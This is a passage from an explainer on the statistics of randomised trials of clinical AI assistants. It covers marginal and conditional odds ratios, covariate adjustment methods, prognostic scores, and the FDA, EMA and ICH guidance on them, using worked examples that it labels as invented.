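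| The conditional odds ratio for each type | Its share of each type, and their risks without the assistant | Each type has the same odds ratio as in the trial |

In this example, the second and third methods both give the right answer of 50 deaths avoided per 1,000. They would give different answers if the severely ill patients at the second hospital had an 80% risk of death instead of 70%. The risk differences would still predict 50, but the odds ratio would predict 40, because an odds ratio of 0.77 lowers a risk of 80% by less than it lowers a risk of 70%.

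Harrell and Senn object that the mix of patients in the new population is usually unknown when a trial is published. That is a problem for a journal reader, but a hospital thinking of buying an assistant can find its own mix in its patient records.

Checking that the odds ratio is the same in both hospitals is much harder. An assistant may work less well where clinicians are too busy to read its advice, or where the records differ from those it was designed for. Phillippo and colleagues note that features of a trial's setting typically cannot be separated from the trial itself. A trial in one hospital has only that hospital's staffing, so its data cannot show how different staffing would change the assistant's effect. If doctors at the second hospital already watched their sickest patients closely, the odds ratio for the severely ill might be 0.90. The assistant would then prevent 22 deaths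 per 1,000 instead of 50, and adjusting for the mix of patients would not reveal the difference.

There is also the question of which measure stays constant. Senn (2022) worries less about whether a trial has a random sample of patients than about getting the scale right. *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine*, an essay from 2019, explains that a doctor's prediction for a new patient will depend on the measure that the doctor assumes to be constant, unless the treatment has no effect. For example, suppose that the intensive care trial had enrolled only the less ill, whose risk fell from 10% to 7.9%. For severely ill patients with a 70% risk, the predictions would be:

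- About 2 deaths avoided per 100 patients if the risk difference is constant.
- About 6 if the odds ratio is constant.
- About 15 if the risk ratio is constant.
- Fewer than 1 if the survival ratio, which compares the chances of surviving, is constant.

Applying an odds ratio to a patient's baseline risk always gives a risk between 0 and 1, but this doesn't show that an assistant's odds ratio is the same at every baseline risk. To find out whether it is, researchers have to include severely ill patients in a trial.

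### Which effect suits which decision?

| Decision | Most useful effect |
|---|---|
| A health system considers buying the tool for everyone | Marginal risk difference, recalculated for its own patients |
| A clinician considers relying on the tool for one patient | Risks with and without the tool among patients of that type |
| A regulator judges whether the tool does more harm than good | Marginal risk difference among the intended patients, with separate results for groups that might be harmed |
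| A payer counts the events avoided | Marginal risk difference multiplied by the number of patients |

Harrell and Senn quote Senn's remark that we usually treat individuals, not populations, with water fluoridation as a rare exception. An AI assistant that a hospital switches on for every patient is more like fluoridation than a pill, because the hospital makes one decision for everyone. It therefore needs to know the total effect on all its patients.

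A doctor with a severely ill patient should care more about the fall from 70% to 64% than about the hospital's average. But these figures describe the effect of having the assistant available, because the trial randomised access to it, not whether doctors followed its advice. They do not show whether the doctor should follow a particular alert, which could be wrong even if the assistant is useful on average.

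Schnuerch and colleagues argue that marginal effects fit regulatory and public health purposes best, because those purposes concern the average benefit in a population. But a tool that helps patients on average can still harm some of them. If a tool prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 among nine-tenths of patients and causes 40 per 1,000 among the rest, it prevents 5 deaths per 1,000 overall. A regulator who saw only the marginal effect might approve it for everyone, when it would be better to exclude the group it harms.

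A payer needs the mean reduction in risk to estimate the total number of deaths prevented. In GUSTO-I, the mean reduction of 1.1 points implies 1,100 fewer deaths among 100,000 similar patients. The median reduction of 0.7 points would wrongly give 700, although it may be a better guide to what a typical patient can expect. Phillippo and colleagues explain that neither a marginal nor a conditional odds ratio alone is enough to judge value for money. An economic model needs the risk of the event under each option, ideally starting from a registry or cohort of the patients the decision will affect. If costs also vary with patients' risks, analysts should calculate the net benefit for each patient and then average it.

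### Why one treatment coefficient does not give a personal effect

A logistic regression with a single treatment coefficient can still predict a different benefit for each patient. In the intensive care example, it predicts a risk reduction of 2 percentage points for the less ill and 6 points for the severely ill. This difference comes entirely from the patients' risks without the assistant, because the model assumes that the odds ratio is the same for everyone. The model therefore cannot show whether the tool fails for some patients.

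Wüthrich and Hothorn call a covariate "predictive" if it changes the treatment's effect, to distinguish it from a prognostic one. To look for predictive covariates, researchers must add interactions, which are terms that let the treatment coefficient vary with a patient's characteristics. Harrell acknowledges that almost no trials are large enough to do this well. Most models therefore omit interactions, and their single treatment coefficient averages over any variation in the effect.

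Even a perfect model with interactions would give the effect for a type of patient, not for an individual. Senn (2004), in *Individual response to treatment*, imagines 1,000 men with erectile dysfunction who each try a new treatment once, with success in 700 cases. This result could occur if the treatment worked 70% of the time for every patient, although people often conclude that it works for 70% of patients.

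A comparison between randomised groups shows the net effect on deaths, but not how many patients the assistant saved and how many it killed. The assistant prevents a net total of about six deaths per 100 severely ill patients. The death rates would be the same whether it saved six people and harmed nobody, or saved 16 and killed ten others through bad advice.

### When reporting both effects is enough

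For a single tool that helps every type of patient, the choice between marginal and conditional odds ratios rarely matters much if the report also gives absolute risks. The intensive care assistant lowers the risk from 10% to 8% in one group, from 70% to 64% in the other and from 40% to 36% overall. A clinician can use the figures for the patient's group and the hospital can use the overall figures, whether the headline odds ratio is 0.77 or 0.85. A different hospital can recalculate the average for its own patients if it is willing to assume that the tool will work as well there.

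When several tools compete, Phillippo and colleagues recommend ranking them by both the marginal effect and the average conditional effect. If the rankings agree, a single choice for everyone may be justified, although some small groups might still do better with another option. If the rankings conflict, they suggest making separate decisions for groups defined by the few characteristics that matter most. In one of their invented examples, the treatment with the fewest bad outcomes overall is not the best for any patient, because a second treatment is better for the three-quarters of patients without a certain biomarker and a third is better for the rest.

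The hospital choosing between tools A and B could likewise use tool A for hard cases and tool B for easy ones. It would then miss 6.8% of diagnoses, fewer than with either tool alone. This requires telling hard cases from easy ones before the diagnosis is known. If the hospital can't do that, it has to choose between missing fewer diagnoses overall and having the better tool for most patients. Reporting both effects makes that choice clear, but the hospital still has to decide which it values more.

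## How does adjusting for baseline covariates sharpen an estimate?

Patients in a trial would have different outcomes even if they all received the same care, and this variation makes the comparison between groups uncertain. Adjustment removes the part of the variation that researchers can predict from baseline covariates.

Suppose that an assistant recommends insulin doses and the outcome is a patient's average blood glucose over the next three days, with standard deviation σ. If half of the n patients are in each group, the variance of the difference between the two means is

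σ²/(n/2) + σ²/(n/2) = 4σ²/n

Baseline covariates, such as glucose on arrival, explain a share R² of the variation in the outcome and leave σ²(1 − R²) unexplained. A linear regression of the outcome on treatment and covariates, which statisticians call analysis of covariance or ANCOVA, estimates the same difference in means with a variance of about

4σ²(1 − R²)/n

With an R² of 0.3, adjustment lowers the estimate's variance by 30%, so 700 patients give as precise an estimate as 1,000 would without adjustment. The confidence interval narrows by only 16%, because its width is proportional to the square root of the variance (√0.7 ≈ 0.84).

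With a single covariate, the adjusted estimate is

difference in outcomes − b × difference in baseline values

where b is how much the outcome rises for each unit of the covariate. If chance gives the assistant's group a baseline glucose that is 0.5 mmol/L higher, and b is 0.6, ANCOVA subtracts 0.3 mmol/L from the raw difference. Over many repeated trials, such accidents would push the raw result up or down, and subtracting them brings the results closer together.

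*The risks and rewards of covariate adjustment in randomized trials* (Kahan, Jairath and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from MIST2, a trial that compared a pair of drugs with placebo in patients with fluid around the lungs. The outcome was the change in the amount of fluid by day 7. Patients on the drugs happened to start with more fluid, so they had more fluid to lose. Adjusting for the starting amount reduced the estimated benefit from 12.3 to 7.6 and the standard error from 4.3 to 2.8.

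Adjustment is useful in large trials too, although people sometimes assume that randomisation will have balanced the groups. Imbalances shrink as a trial grows, but so does the standard error, so the imbalances stay just as large relative to it. Van Lancker and colleagues add that when a covariate happens to be perfectly balanced, adjusting for it leaves the estimate unchanged but still tends to lower its standard error.

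### Why logistic regression behaves differently

In MIST2, adjustment had a different effect on a yes-or-no outcome, the need for surgery within 90 days. The log odds ratio went from −1.14 to −1.46, so the odds ratio moved further from 1, from 0.32 to 0.23. The standard error rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.87, but the ratio of the estimate's size to its standard error, which determines statistical significance, rose from 1.36 to 1.67.

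Adjusting for baseline covariates can make an estimated odds ratio less precise and still increase the power to detect an effect. Daniel and colleagues explain that the unadjusted and adjusted standard errors belong to different effects, one marginal and one conditional, so comparing them is not meaningful. Power can be compared, because a treatment that does nothing has an odds ratio of 1 on either definition. Power increases because, when a treatment works, adjustment moves the odds ratio away from 1 by more than it increases the standard error.

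Researchers can also gain power from covariate adjustment when they want a marginal effect. Van Lancker and colleagues point out that, in large samples, testing the marginal risk difference calculated from a logistic regression without interactions is as powerful as testing the regression's treatment coefficient.

### Why rare outcomes gain little

For a yes-or-no outcome with average risk p, the total variance is p(1 − p). The share a covariate explains is the variance of the risk across its groups, divided by p(1 − p). The table shows this share for the three pairs of risks from the earlier non-collapsibility example.

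| Risks in two equal groups | Average risk | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 3.5% | 2% | 1% |
| 35% and 45% | 40% | 1% |
| 10% and 70% | 40% | 38% |

In the first and last rows, one group has seven times the risk of the other. Yet the covariate explains 38% of the variation in the last row and only 1% in the first, because 96.5% of the high-risk patients in the first row don't have the outcome. Adjustment is therefore unlikely to help much in a trial of an assistant meant to prevent a complication that affects one patient in 50, even with a good predictor.

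### The FDA's six steps on a small trial

A hypothetical trial randomises 240 ward patients to test an AI alert that warns when a patient is deteriorating. The outcome is transfer to intensive care or death within seven days. The covariate is whether the patient's early-warning score, which nurses calculate from vital signs, was high or low before randomisation.

| Early-warning score | Outcome with the alert | Outcome without the alert |
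|---|---|---|
| High | 16 of 48 (33.3%) | 20 of 40 (50.0%) |
| Low | 8 of 72 (11.1%) | 16 of 80 (20.0%) |
| All patients | 24 of 120 (20.0%) | 36 of 120 (30.0%) |

The raw risk difference is −10 percentage points and the raw odds ratio is 0.58. By chance, the alert's group has more high-scoring patients, so the raw figures probably understate the benefit. The FDA sets out six steps for standardisation, also called g-computation:

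1. Fit a logistic regression of the outcome on treatment and the covariates. Here it gives log-odds = −1.39 − 0.69 × alert + 1.39 × high score.
2. Predict every patient's risk with the alert, including the patients who did not have it. The model gives 33.3% for a high score and 11.1% for a low one.
3. Average those predictions over all 240 patients, of whom 88 had a high score and 152 a low one: (88 × 33.3% + 152 × 11.1%)/240 = 19.3%.
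4. Predict every patient's risk without the alert, which is 50% for a high score and 20% for a low one.
5. Average again: (88 × 50% + 152 × 20%)/240 = 31.0%.
6. Compare the two averages. The marginal risk difference is 19.3 − 31.0 = −11.7 points, and the marginal odds ratio is (0.193/0.807)/(0.310/0.690) = 0.53.

The regression's own odds ratio is e^−0.69 = 0.50, which is the conditional effect. So the trial has three odds ratios: 0.58 from the raw counts, 0.53 after standardisation and 0.50 from the regression. The first two estimate the same marginal effect and differ because of the chance imbalance, while the last two differ because odds ratios are non-collapsible.

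The model fits these data perfectly because they were made up to have an odds ratio of 0.50 in both rows. Real data won't fit this well, but standardisation doesn't need the model to be right. A logistic regression with an intercept and a treatment term always makes the average prediction in each trial arm equal the observed rate in that arm. The model then only corrects for differences in covariates between the arms, which randomisation keeps small. Van Lancker and colleagues conclude that a wrong model introduces no bias in large samples, though it may lose some precision. They prefer to fit a separate model in each arm, which lets the effect vary with the covariates.

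### Weighting and augmented estimators

Inverse probability weighting estimates a marginal effect by modelling which arm each patient was in, rather than the outcome. Of the 88 high-scoring patients, 48 (54.5%) had the alert, as did 72 of the 152 low-scoring patients (47.4%). Each patient with the alert is weighted by 1 divided by the proportion for their score group, so high-scoring patients count 1.83 times and low-scoring ones 2.11 times. With the alert, there were 16 events among high-scoring patients and 8 among low-scoring ones, so the weighted number of events is 16 × 1.83 + 8 × 2.11 = 46.2 out of 240, or 19.3%. The same calculation for the other arm gives 31.0%.

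Both figures match standardisation exactly here because the only covariate has two values. Although every patient had a 50% chance of getting the alert, we use the estimated proportions because they capture the chance imbalance that needs correcting. Using 50% for every patient would only reproduce the raw comparison.

Augmented estimators combine predictions with a correction. To estimate the risk with the alert, they take

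average prediction for all patients + average of (outcome − prediction) among patients who had the alert

Suppose the researchers borrow a model from another hospital that predicts risks of 20% and 5% with the alert, which are far too low. The average prediction for all 240 patients is 10.5%. Among patients who had the alert, the average prediction is 11% but the observed rate is 20%, so the correction adds 9 points to the 10.5%. The result is 19.5%, close to the 19.3% from the model that fits perfectly.

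Statisticians call such estimators doubly robust because they are right in large samples if either the outcome model or the model of who gets the treatment is right. In a randomised trial the treatment model is known from the design, so a bad outcome model only makes the estimate less precise. *The RobinCar Family* (Bannick, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes free software for these methods. When the outcome model is an ordinary logistic regression, the correction is zero and the augmented estimator is the same as standardisation. The correction is more useful for machine-learning models, whose average predictions may not match the observed rates. These models also need cross-fitting, which means predicting each patient's outcome from a model trained on other patients.

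ANCOVA also works for yes-or-no outcomes, coded 1 and 0, and gives a risk difference. With two equal arms and a large sample, it is at least as precise as the unadjusted comparison, even when the straight-line model is wrong. Logistic standardisation lacks this guarantee, but Bannick and colleagues add a calibration step that provides it under simple randomisation.

### Getting the standard error right

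After standardisation, it is tempting to take the 240 predicted differences, −16.7 points for high-scoring patients and −8.9 for the rest, and calculate a standard error from how much they vary. In the alert trial this would give 0.24 points, which is absurdly small because it ignores the uncertainty in the predictions. Van Lancker and colleagues give a correct formula. With equal arms, each patient contributes

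- h₁ − h₀ + 2(Y − h₁) if they had the alert
- h₁ − h₀ − 2(Y − h₀) if they did not

where Y is the outcome and h₁ and h₀ are the predicted risks with and without the alert. The variance of these 240 values, divided by 240, is the variance of the estimate. The standard error comes to 5.3 points, compared with 5.6 for the raw risk difference, so adjustment reduced the variance by about 8%. The confidence interval runs from −22.2 to −1.3 points, whereas the raw one runs from −20.9 to +0.9. Most of that change comes from correcting the imbalance, not from the smaller standard error.

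This formula gives a robust, or "sandwich", standard error, which remains valid in large samples even when the model is wrong. The FDA accepts the ordinary standard errors from a linear regression in a trial with two equal arms, and recommends robust ones in other settings. Another option is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the trial's own patients, repeats the whole analysis on each, and measures how much the estimates vary.

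Many trials use stratified randomisation, which balances the arms within groups such as hospitals or levels of severity. This balance makes the results less variable, but an analysis that leaves out the stratification factors doesn't account for this and overstates the standard error. In the MIST2 trial, according to Kahan and colleagues, leaving them out made standard errors about 15% too large and reduced power from 80% to 59%. They cite a review in which 63% of trials used stratification, but only 26% of those properly accounted for it in the main analysis. Tim Morris and colleagues also treat adjusting for stratification factors as necessary in *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually randomised trials*.

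**Small samples.** The formulas rely on having many patients per covariate. Van Lancker and colleagues suggest a correction that multiplies the estimated variance by (m − 1)/(m − p − 1), for equal arms of m patients and p covariates in each arm's model. With ten covariates, the correction increases the estimated variance by 34% for 40 patients per arm, but by only 3% for 400.

Without a correction, false positives become more common as covariates are added. Wüthrich, Baillie and Dandl (2026), in *Randomization-Based Nonparanormal Adjusted Marginal Inference*, simulated trials of a treatment with no effect, using 82 patients and a continuous outcome. A standard test of the adjusted effect should have given a significant result 5% of the time, but gave one in about 5.5% of trials with one covariate and 9% with 15. A randomisation test kept the rate at about 5%. This test repeatedly shuffles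 the treatment labels in ways the real randomisation allowed, and checks how often the shuffled data give a result as extreme as the real one. Trials with few clusters can adjust for even fewer covariates.

### How much do real trials gain?

The broadest evidence comes from Shao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?* They searched four public repositories for individual patient data and assembled 50 trials with 29,094 participants. These trials, which included two of kidney-injury alerts and one of computer-aided chest X-ray screening, provided 574 comparisons of a treatment on an outcome: 445 continuous and 129 yes-or-no. For each comparison, the researchers estimated the marginal effect without adjustment and with several adjusted methods, using three sets of covariates:

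- every baseline covariate available
- the three most strongly correlated with the outcome in the trial's own data
- a standard set, consisting of the baseline value of the outcome, stratification factors, age, sex and weight where available

Adjustment reduced the variance of the estimates by a median of 13.3% for continuous outcomes and 4.6% for yes-or-no outcomes. These reductions would raise a trial's power from 80% to about 85% and 82%, respectively. ANCOVA with the standard set of covariates did better than most methods on yes-or-no outcomes, with a median reduction of 10.6%. The adjusted estimates were as likely to be above the unadjusted ones as below them.

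Shao and colleagues also counted how often adjustment changed whether a result was statistically significant. For continuous outcomes, ANCOVA with the standard set of covariates made 6% of the non-significant results significant and 2% of the significant results non-significant. With every covariate, the figures were 17% and 4%. Machine-learning methods were no more precise than simple regression. When given every covariate, one of them returned no result in 12% of the comparisons with yes-or-no outcomes, mostly because the outcomes were rare.

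The larger gains from using every covariate may be overstated. Shao and colleagues measured precision by the estimated standard errors, which can be too small when there are many covariates and few patients. Some of the newly significant results may therefore be false positives. The gains from the set of three may also be overstated, because researchers could not have known which three to choose before seeing the outcomes. To avoid both problems, researchers can follow the advice Shao and colleagues draw from their results, which is to use a simple regression with robust standard errors and name in advance a few covariates that clinicians already know to be prognostic.

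The gain depends heavily on the covariates. Kahan and colleagues simulated 12 outcomes based on eight real studies and adjusted for covariates known to be prognostic. Power rose from 80% to a median of 92.6%, and an unadjusted trial would need about 50% more patients to reach that power. Wüthrich and colleagues analysed 20 company trials with time-to-event outcomes, in which the covariates explained a median of only 6% of the variation. Adjustment reduced the number of events needed by a median of 3% to 4%, depending on the method, and never changed whether a result was significant. However, their unadjusted analysis already accounted for the stratification factors, so the 3% to 4% excludes the benefit of adjusting for those factors.

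### A kidney alert reanalysed

One trial in that collection is close to the subject of AI assistants. It tested an automated pop-up that alerted clinicians when a patient had acute kidney injury and linked to a set of suggested orders. It randomised 6,030 adult inpatients, 3,059 to the alert and 2,971 to usual care. *Covariate Adjustment for Time-Restricted Marginal Win Statistics in Randomized Trials* (2026) reanalyses the trial with a method that ranks outcomes by how serious they are.

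The method compares every patient who had the alert with every patient who did not, which gives about nine million pairs. If only one patient in a pair died within 14 days, the other wins. If both or neither died, the method compares them on dialysis and then, if they are still tied, on worsening of the kidney injury. The net benefit is the share of pairs that patients with the alert won minus the share they lost.

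| | Net benefit | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | −0.0035 | 0.0106 | −0.0243 to 0.0173 |
| Adjusted | −0.0079 | 0.0101 | −0.0277 to 0.0119 |

The adjusted analysis used seven baseline covariates: hospital, age over 90, sex, whether the patient was in intensive care, a score for other illnesses, diabetes and heart failure. Adjustment reduced the standard error by about 5% and the variance by about 9%, as much as enrolling about 600 more patients would have. Neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted analysis found evidence that the alert helped.

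In the same paper's simulations, adjustment reduced the variance by 23% to 30%, but the researchers had made up covariates that predicted the outcomes well. The 9% reduction is a more realistic guide for a hospital planning an alert trial with covariates and outcomes similar to those behind that figure. It is still a worthwhile gain, and it comes from information the hospital has already collected.

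### The tool's own risk score as a covariate

Trials of predictive AI have an unusual source of covariates in the software's own risk scores. Many alert systems calculate a score for each patient and show it to clinicians if it is high enough. A trial can run the software in both arms and hide the output in one. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) notes that this makes alert systems well suited to randomised trials. The hidden scores also give researchers a baseline prediction for the control group, from a model designed to predict the outcome or something close to it.

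The score can validly be used this way if it depends only on information recorded before randomisation and the same version of the software calculates it in both arms. Clinicians in the control arm must not see it, or they would in effect be using the tool. The score does not have to be accurate. If it predicts twice as many deaths as occur but ranks patients well, a regression will rescale it, and if it does not help predict the outcome, the trial loses only a little precision.

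Adjustment becomes a problem with scores that the software keeps updating. Suppose an alert prompts earlier treatment, which lowers the share of patients with a high score after one day from 50% to 30%. In both arms, 20% of patients with a high score at that point die, compared with 4% of the rest.

| | High score after one day | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Without the alert | 50% | 12.0% |
| With the alert | 30% | 8.8% |

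The alert prevents 3.2 deaths per 100 patients, but an analysis that adjusts for the one-day score would show no effect. It compares patients with the same score, who die at the same rate in both arms, and so removes the route by which the alert saved lives. Van Lancker and colleagues warn of a second problem with adjusting for covariates measured after randomisation. Patients who still have a high score despite the alert may be sicker in ways nobody recorded, so comparing them with high-scoring control patients can create a difference that the alert did not cause.

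Even a score from the first few minutes of care can be unsuitable as a baseline covariate if the assistant affects it. Clinical officers in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult wrote better notes when they had the assistant. A risk score calculated from those notes would partly reflect the patient's trial arm, because a more complete note might make the same patient look sicker.

| When the software calculates the score | Usable as a baseline covariate? |
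|---|---|
| On admission, before randomisation | Yes |
| When a patient first crosses the alert threshold, if randomisation follows | Yes |
| After the trial, with a frozen model that never saw the trial's outcomes and uses only data from before randomisation | Yes |
| The day after randomisation | No |
| From notes written with the assistant switched on | No |

A trial that randomises patients on admission but shows an alert only once the score crosses a threshold should adjust for the admission score, not the later one. Researchers should also check how much the score adds to simpler covariates. A deterioration model that draws mainly on vital signs may add little to the nurses' early-warning score, and the FDA notes that covariates closely related to each other bring smaller gains in precision.

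### Scores built from earlier patients

Researchers can also adjust for a single score that predicts how each trial patient would fare without the new treatment. They get this score from a model trained on earlier patients who had usual care. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) describes a version called PROCOVA, developed by the company Unlearn.AI. Its example is AWARE, a trial of an Alzheimer's drug in 453 people. After the trial ended, researchers trained a model on data from 6,736 people in earlier studies and used its predictions as a covariate.

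A flexible model can learn from thousands of past patients without using up the trial's own data. That may be a better use of machine learning than fitting a model within the trial, where Shao and colleagues found no advantage. A hospital testing an AI assistant is well placed to train a model on past patients, since its records contain many who were treated before it had the tool.

Those earlier patients may differ from the ones in the trial, or care may have changed since. This makes the score less useful but does not bias the result, because the estimate still comes from comparing randomised groups. Ratitch and Farjat (2025), in *Acceptability of prognostic score covariate adjustment and Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, list reduced efficiency as the only drawback of such a mismatch. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026) extends the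 argument to marginal hazard ratios. The 1 − R² limit applies to the score as it does to any other covariate, so with a sophisticated score that explains 5% of the variation, the trial needs about 5% fewer patients. Van Lancker and colleagues think it safer to include a few ordinary covariates, such as the baseline value of the outcome, alongside the score.

If no earlier data exist, researchers can train the score on the trial itself. *"Within-trial" prognostic score adjustment is targeted maximum likelihood estimation* (2025) argues that this amounts to using targeted maximum likelihood estimation, an existing method that updates a model's predictions so that they give a valid estimate of the treatment effect. Shao and colleagues tested this method along with other machine-learning methods.

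### Choosing covariates in advance

The invented alert trial shows why a company has to choose its analysis before seeing the results. Only the adjusted confidence interval excludes zero, so a company that looked at both analyses could report the adjusted one and call the alert effective. If the imbalance had gone the other way, it could have reported the raw one. Each analysis is valid by itself, but picking the more favourable of the two produces too many false positives. With ten candidate covariates, there are 1,024 possible sets. The FDA therefore asks drug companies to specify the adjustment procedure in detail before anyone sees outcomes by treatment group.

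Some selection methods cause the same problem without any intent to mislead. Kahan and colleagues cite reviews in which 16% to 31% of trials chose covariates by statistical significance or by how unbalanced they turned out to be. Researchers can let an algorithm choose, but only if they specify the algorithm and its candidate covariates in advance and use a method that gives valid standard errors after selection.

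If a covariate chosen in advance turns out not to predict the outcome, adjusting for it reduces power only slightly in a trial of reasonable size. When Kahan and colleagues added three covariates unrelated to the outcome, power fell from 80% to 78.5% at worst. They therefore recommend including a few covariates that are only suspected of being prognostic, except in small trials with yes-or-no or time-to-event outcomes.

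The plan also needs to cover missing covariate values, which are likely if the covariate is a software score and the software was sometimes down. Dropping those patients could easily lose more precision than the adjustment gains. Kahan and colleagues recommend filling each gap with the average of the observed values. This is safe in a randomised trial because gaps in the baseline data can't depend on a treatment assigned later, but it would be risky in a non-randomised study.

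## What do regulators and reporting standards ask for?

Drug regulators have adopted much of this statistical advice as policy, including the advice to choose covariates before seeing the results. AI assistants, however, come under medical device law, if any law covers them, and device regulators have published much less about how to analyse a trial. Medical journals have their own expectations about what authors should report.

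### The FDA's advice on drug trials

The FDA issued its guidance on covariate adjustment in May 2023, after a draft in 2021. The main points for sponsors, the companies or institutions responsible for a trial, are:

- An unadjusted analysis is acceptable as the primary analysis of efficacy.
- Sponsors can adjust for baseline covariates, and the FDA recommends the ones they expect to be most strongly associated with the outcome.
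- Sponsors should specify the detailed procedure before any unblinding of comparative data.
- Sponsors should state, as part of the estimand, whether the effect of interest is conditional or unconditional.

The FDA encourages covariate adjustment but doesn't require it. Choosing the method in advance matters more, because FDA reviewers give the prespecified primary analysis priority over later analyses that use other models or covariates.

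The FDA accepts both marginal and conditional effects but makes it easier to use marginal ones. Sponsors can use covariates to estimate a marginal effect if the method needs roughly the same minimal assumptions as an unadjusted analysis. If they want to estimate a conditional effect with a logistic or similar regression, they should discuss the proposal with FDA reviewers, including any plans to check the model's assumptions. EFSPI's *Charter*, a 2026 plan from a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, describes the guidance as nudging sponsors towards marginal effects, which seems fair. In the FDA's biomarker example, a sponsor could report either the marginal odds ratio of 4.8 or the conditional odds ratio of 8.0, as long as it had specified which effect it would estimate in advance.

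The FDA guidance has several limits that matter for AI trials. It is not binding, and the FDA uses "should" to mean recommended, not required. It covers only drugs and biological products, and the FDA's device centre was not among the offices that issued it. It does not cover machine-learning methods of adjustment, Bayesian methods or repeated measurements of an outcome, and it gives no advice on trials that randomise clinicians or clinics.

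The FDA says in its guidance that sponsors may find it useful to form prognostic indices from previous studies, but it is unclear whether the guidance covers an index that a hospital builds by training a machine learning model on its earlier patients. The guidance was still the FDA's reference in June 2026, when the agency's Daniel Rubin presented its recommendations in a webinar listed in PSI's *Video-on-Demand Library* (2026).

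### Europe's older guideline

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) *Guideline on adjustment for baseline covariates in clinical trials* (2015) is older than the FDA's policy. It is similar in most respects but stricter about the model.

| | FDA, 2023 | EMA, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | Recommended, not expected | Not always necessary, but generally improves efficiency |
| Which covariates | Those most strongly associated with the outcome, and usually the stratification factors | Those at least moderately associated with the outcome, and usually the stratification factors |
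| How many | Few relative to the sample size, or discuss with reviewers | Only a few, each with a justification |
| Choosing covariates from the trial's own data | Discuss with reviewers | Avoid |
| Letting the effect vary with covariates | Allowed in a linear model that still estimates the average effect | Not in the primary model |
| Marginal or conditional | State which | Explain what the estimated effect means |

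Read literally, EMA's rule against treatment-by-covariate interactions excludes a primary analysis that fits a separate model in each trial arm, a newer approach that Van Lancker and colleagues prefer. The rule makes sense when the main result is a regression's treatment coefficient, because interactions change what that coefficient means. It makes much less sense for standardisation, which estimates the treatment effect by averaging the model's predictions.

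EMA also wants sponsors to explain any large disagreement between adjusted and unadjusted results. In the invented trial of a deterioration alert, the company could point to the chance imbalance in early-warning scores. EMA warns that a very large unexplained difference could make the results inconclusive. It also says sponsors should not choose covariates for the primary analysis because they turned out to be unbalanced, but can examine such imbalances in a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the analysis under different assumptions.

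The guideline predates the estimand addendum and does not use the word "estimand", but it warns that adjusted and unadjusted effects have different interpretations in non-linear models. When EMA consulted on a formal opinion about PROCOVA, the prognostic-score method, one respondent also asked for an update to the 2015 guideline and pointed to the FDA's draft, according to EMA's published overview of the comments.

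EMA has decided to supplement the guideline with questions and answers on "synthetic" covariates, which combine several measurements into one prognostic score. Kit Roes, who chairs the agency's Methodology Working Party, had listed this work among projects to start in 2025. EMA's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025) postponed the start to 2026, and Lewandowski and Neven refer to that plan as adopted. No draft of the questions and answers appears to be public as of December 2026.

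Minutes published by EFSPI (2026) give some idea of what they might contain. At a meeting with industry statisticians in May 2026, two statisticians from the European regulatory network called synthetic covariates problematic because nobody can interpret them. The two regulatory statisticians were also concerned that each company would bring its own. EFSPI's members replied that it is unclear why anyone needs to interpret a synthetic covariate whose only purpose is to improve precision.

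Industry has the better argument when the estimand is a marginal effect, because a poor score then only makes the estimate somewhat less precise. The regulators' concern is stronger for a conditional odds ratio, because two companies with different scores would be estimating different effects. The same would apply to an AI tool's own risk score, since every developer has a different one.

The regulators also doubted whether sponsors should use adjustment to justify smaller trials, because a trial needs enough patients to study safety, secondary outcomes and subgroups. This is a good reason for caution in AI trials. Adjustment may let a hospital enrol 15% fewer patients for a common outcome, but it barely improves the precision of estimates for rare harms, so the hospital would learn less about safety from the smaller trial. The FDA is more permissive and lets sponsors base the sample size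 on either an adjusted or an unadjusted analysis, noting that the unadjusted calculation will often be more conservative.

These are the views of two assessors at one meeting, not EMA policy. They did agree that the difference between marginal and conditional effects is a key consideration. The 2015 guideline covers this difference in only a few sentences.

### The international addendum on estimands

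Under the ICH addendum, a trial protocol should define a primary estimand. The protocol and analysis plan should also specify the main method for estimating it and a sensitivity analysis that tests the method's assumptions. The plan should be detailed enough for a third party to replicate the analysis precisely. Sponsors should do the same for secondary objectives that are likely to support a regulatory decision, but they don't need to define an estimand for every exploratory objective. The addendum applies to safety as well as efficacy.

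ICH E9(R1) does not address the choice between marginal and conditional effects. It includes a "population-level summary" in the estimand, and a sponsor could write "odds ratio" there and seem to have completed the estimand without specifying whether the effect was marginal or conditional. The FDA's 2023 guidance covers this choice for drug trials in the United States.

ICH also warns that a per-protocol analysis, which includes only patients whose treatment followed the protocol, may not correspond to any relevant estimand. Patients who follow the protocol in one arm may differ from those who follow it in the other. An AI trial would have the same problem if it compared patients whose clinicians had followed the software's advice with the whole control group.

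ICH also says that changing the estimand during a trial can reduce the trial's credibility, and that sponsors should usually record the change by amending the protocol. This advice applies to software updates. If a hospital's estimand specifies version 1.0 of an assistant and the developer installs version 2.0 halfway through, the trial no longer compares the treatments specified in the protocol.

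ICH wrote the addendum for medicines. A hospital can also use it in a trial of software, and the statistics are the same, but no drug regulator will check whether the hospital follows it.

### What the FDA asks of medical software

The FDA's device centre requires a company seeking full approval for a high-risk device to provide "valid scientific evidence" of safety and effectiveness. Under American regulations, this evidence can include partially controlled studies and well-documented case histories, as well as well-controlled investigations. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Many companies do this without a trial of patient outcomes.

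The centre's main advice on pivotal studies, which provide the main evidence for a device, dates from 2013. The centre favours randomised, masked and controlled trials where practical, but it also accepts other designs, including comparisons with historical controls. A pivotal study of a diagnostic device can measure how well the device's output agrees with a reference standard without following patient outcomes. The advice predates the ICH addendum by six years, so it does not ask for an estimand in ICH's sense. It also does not require covariate adjustment. The FDA can still ask for a randomised trial of a particular product.

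Many assistants never reach this stage, because the law does not count them as devices. The rules now in force are in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version published three weeks earlier. Software escapes the device definition if it meets all four of these criteria:

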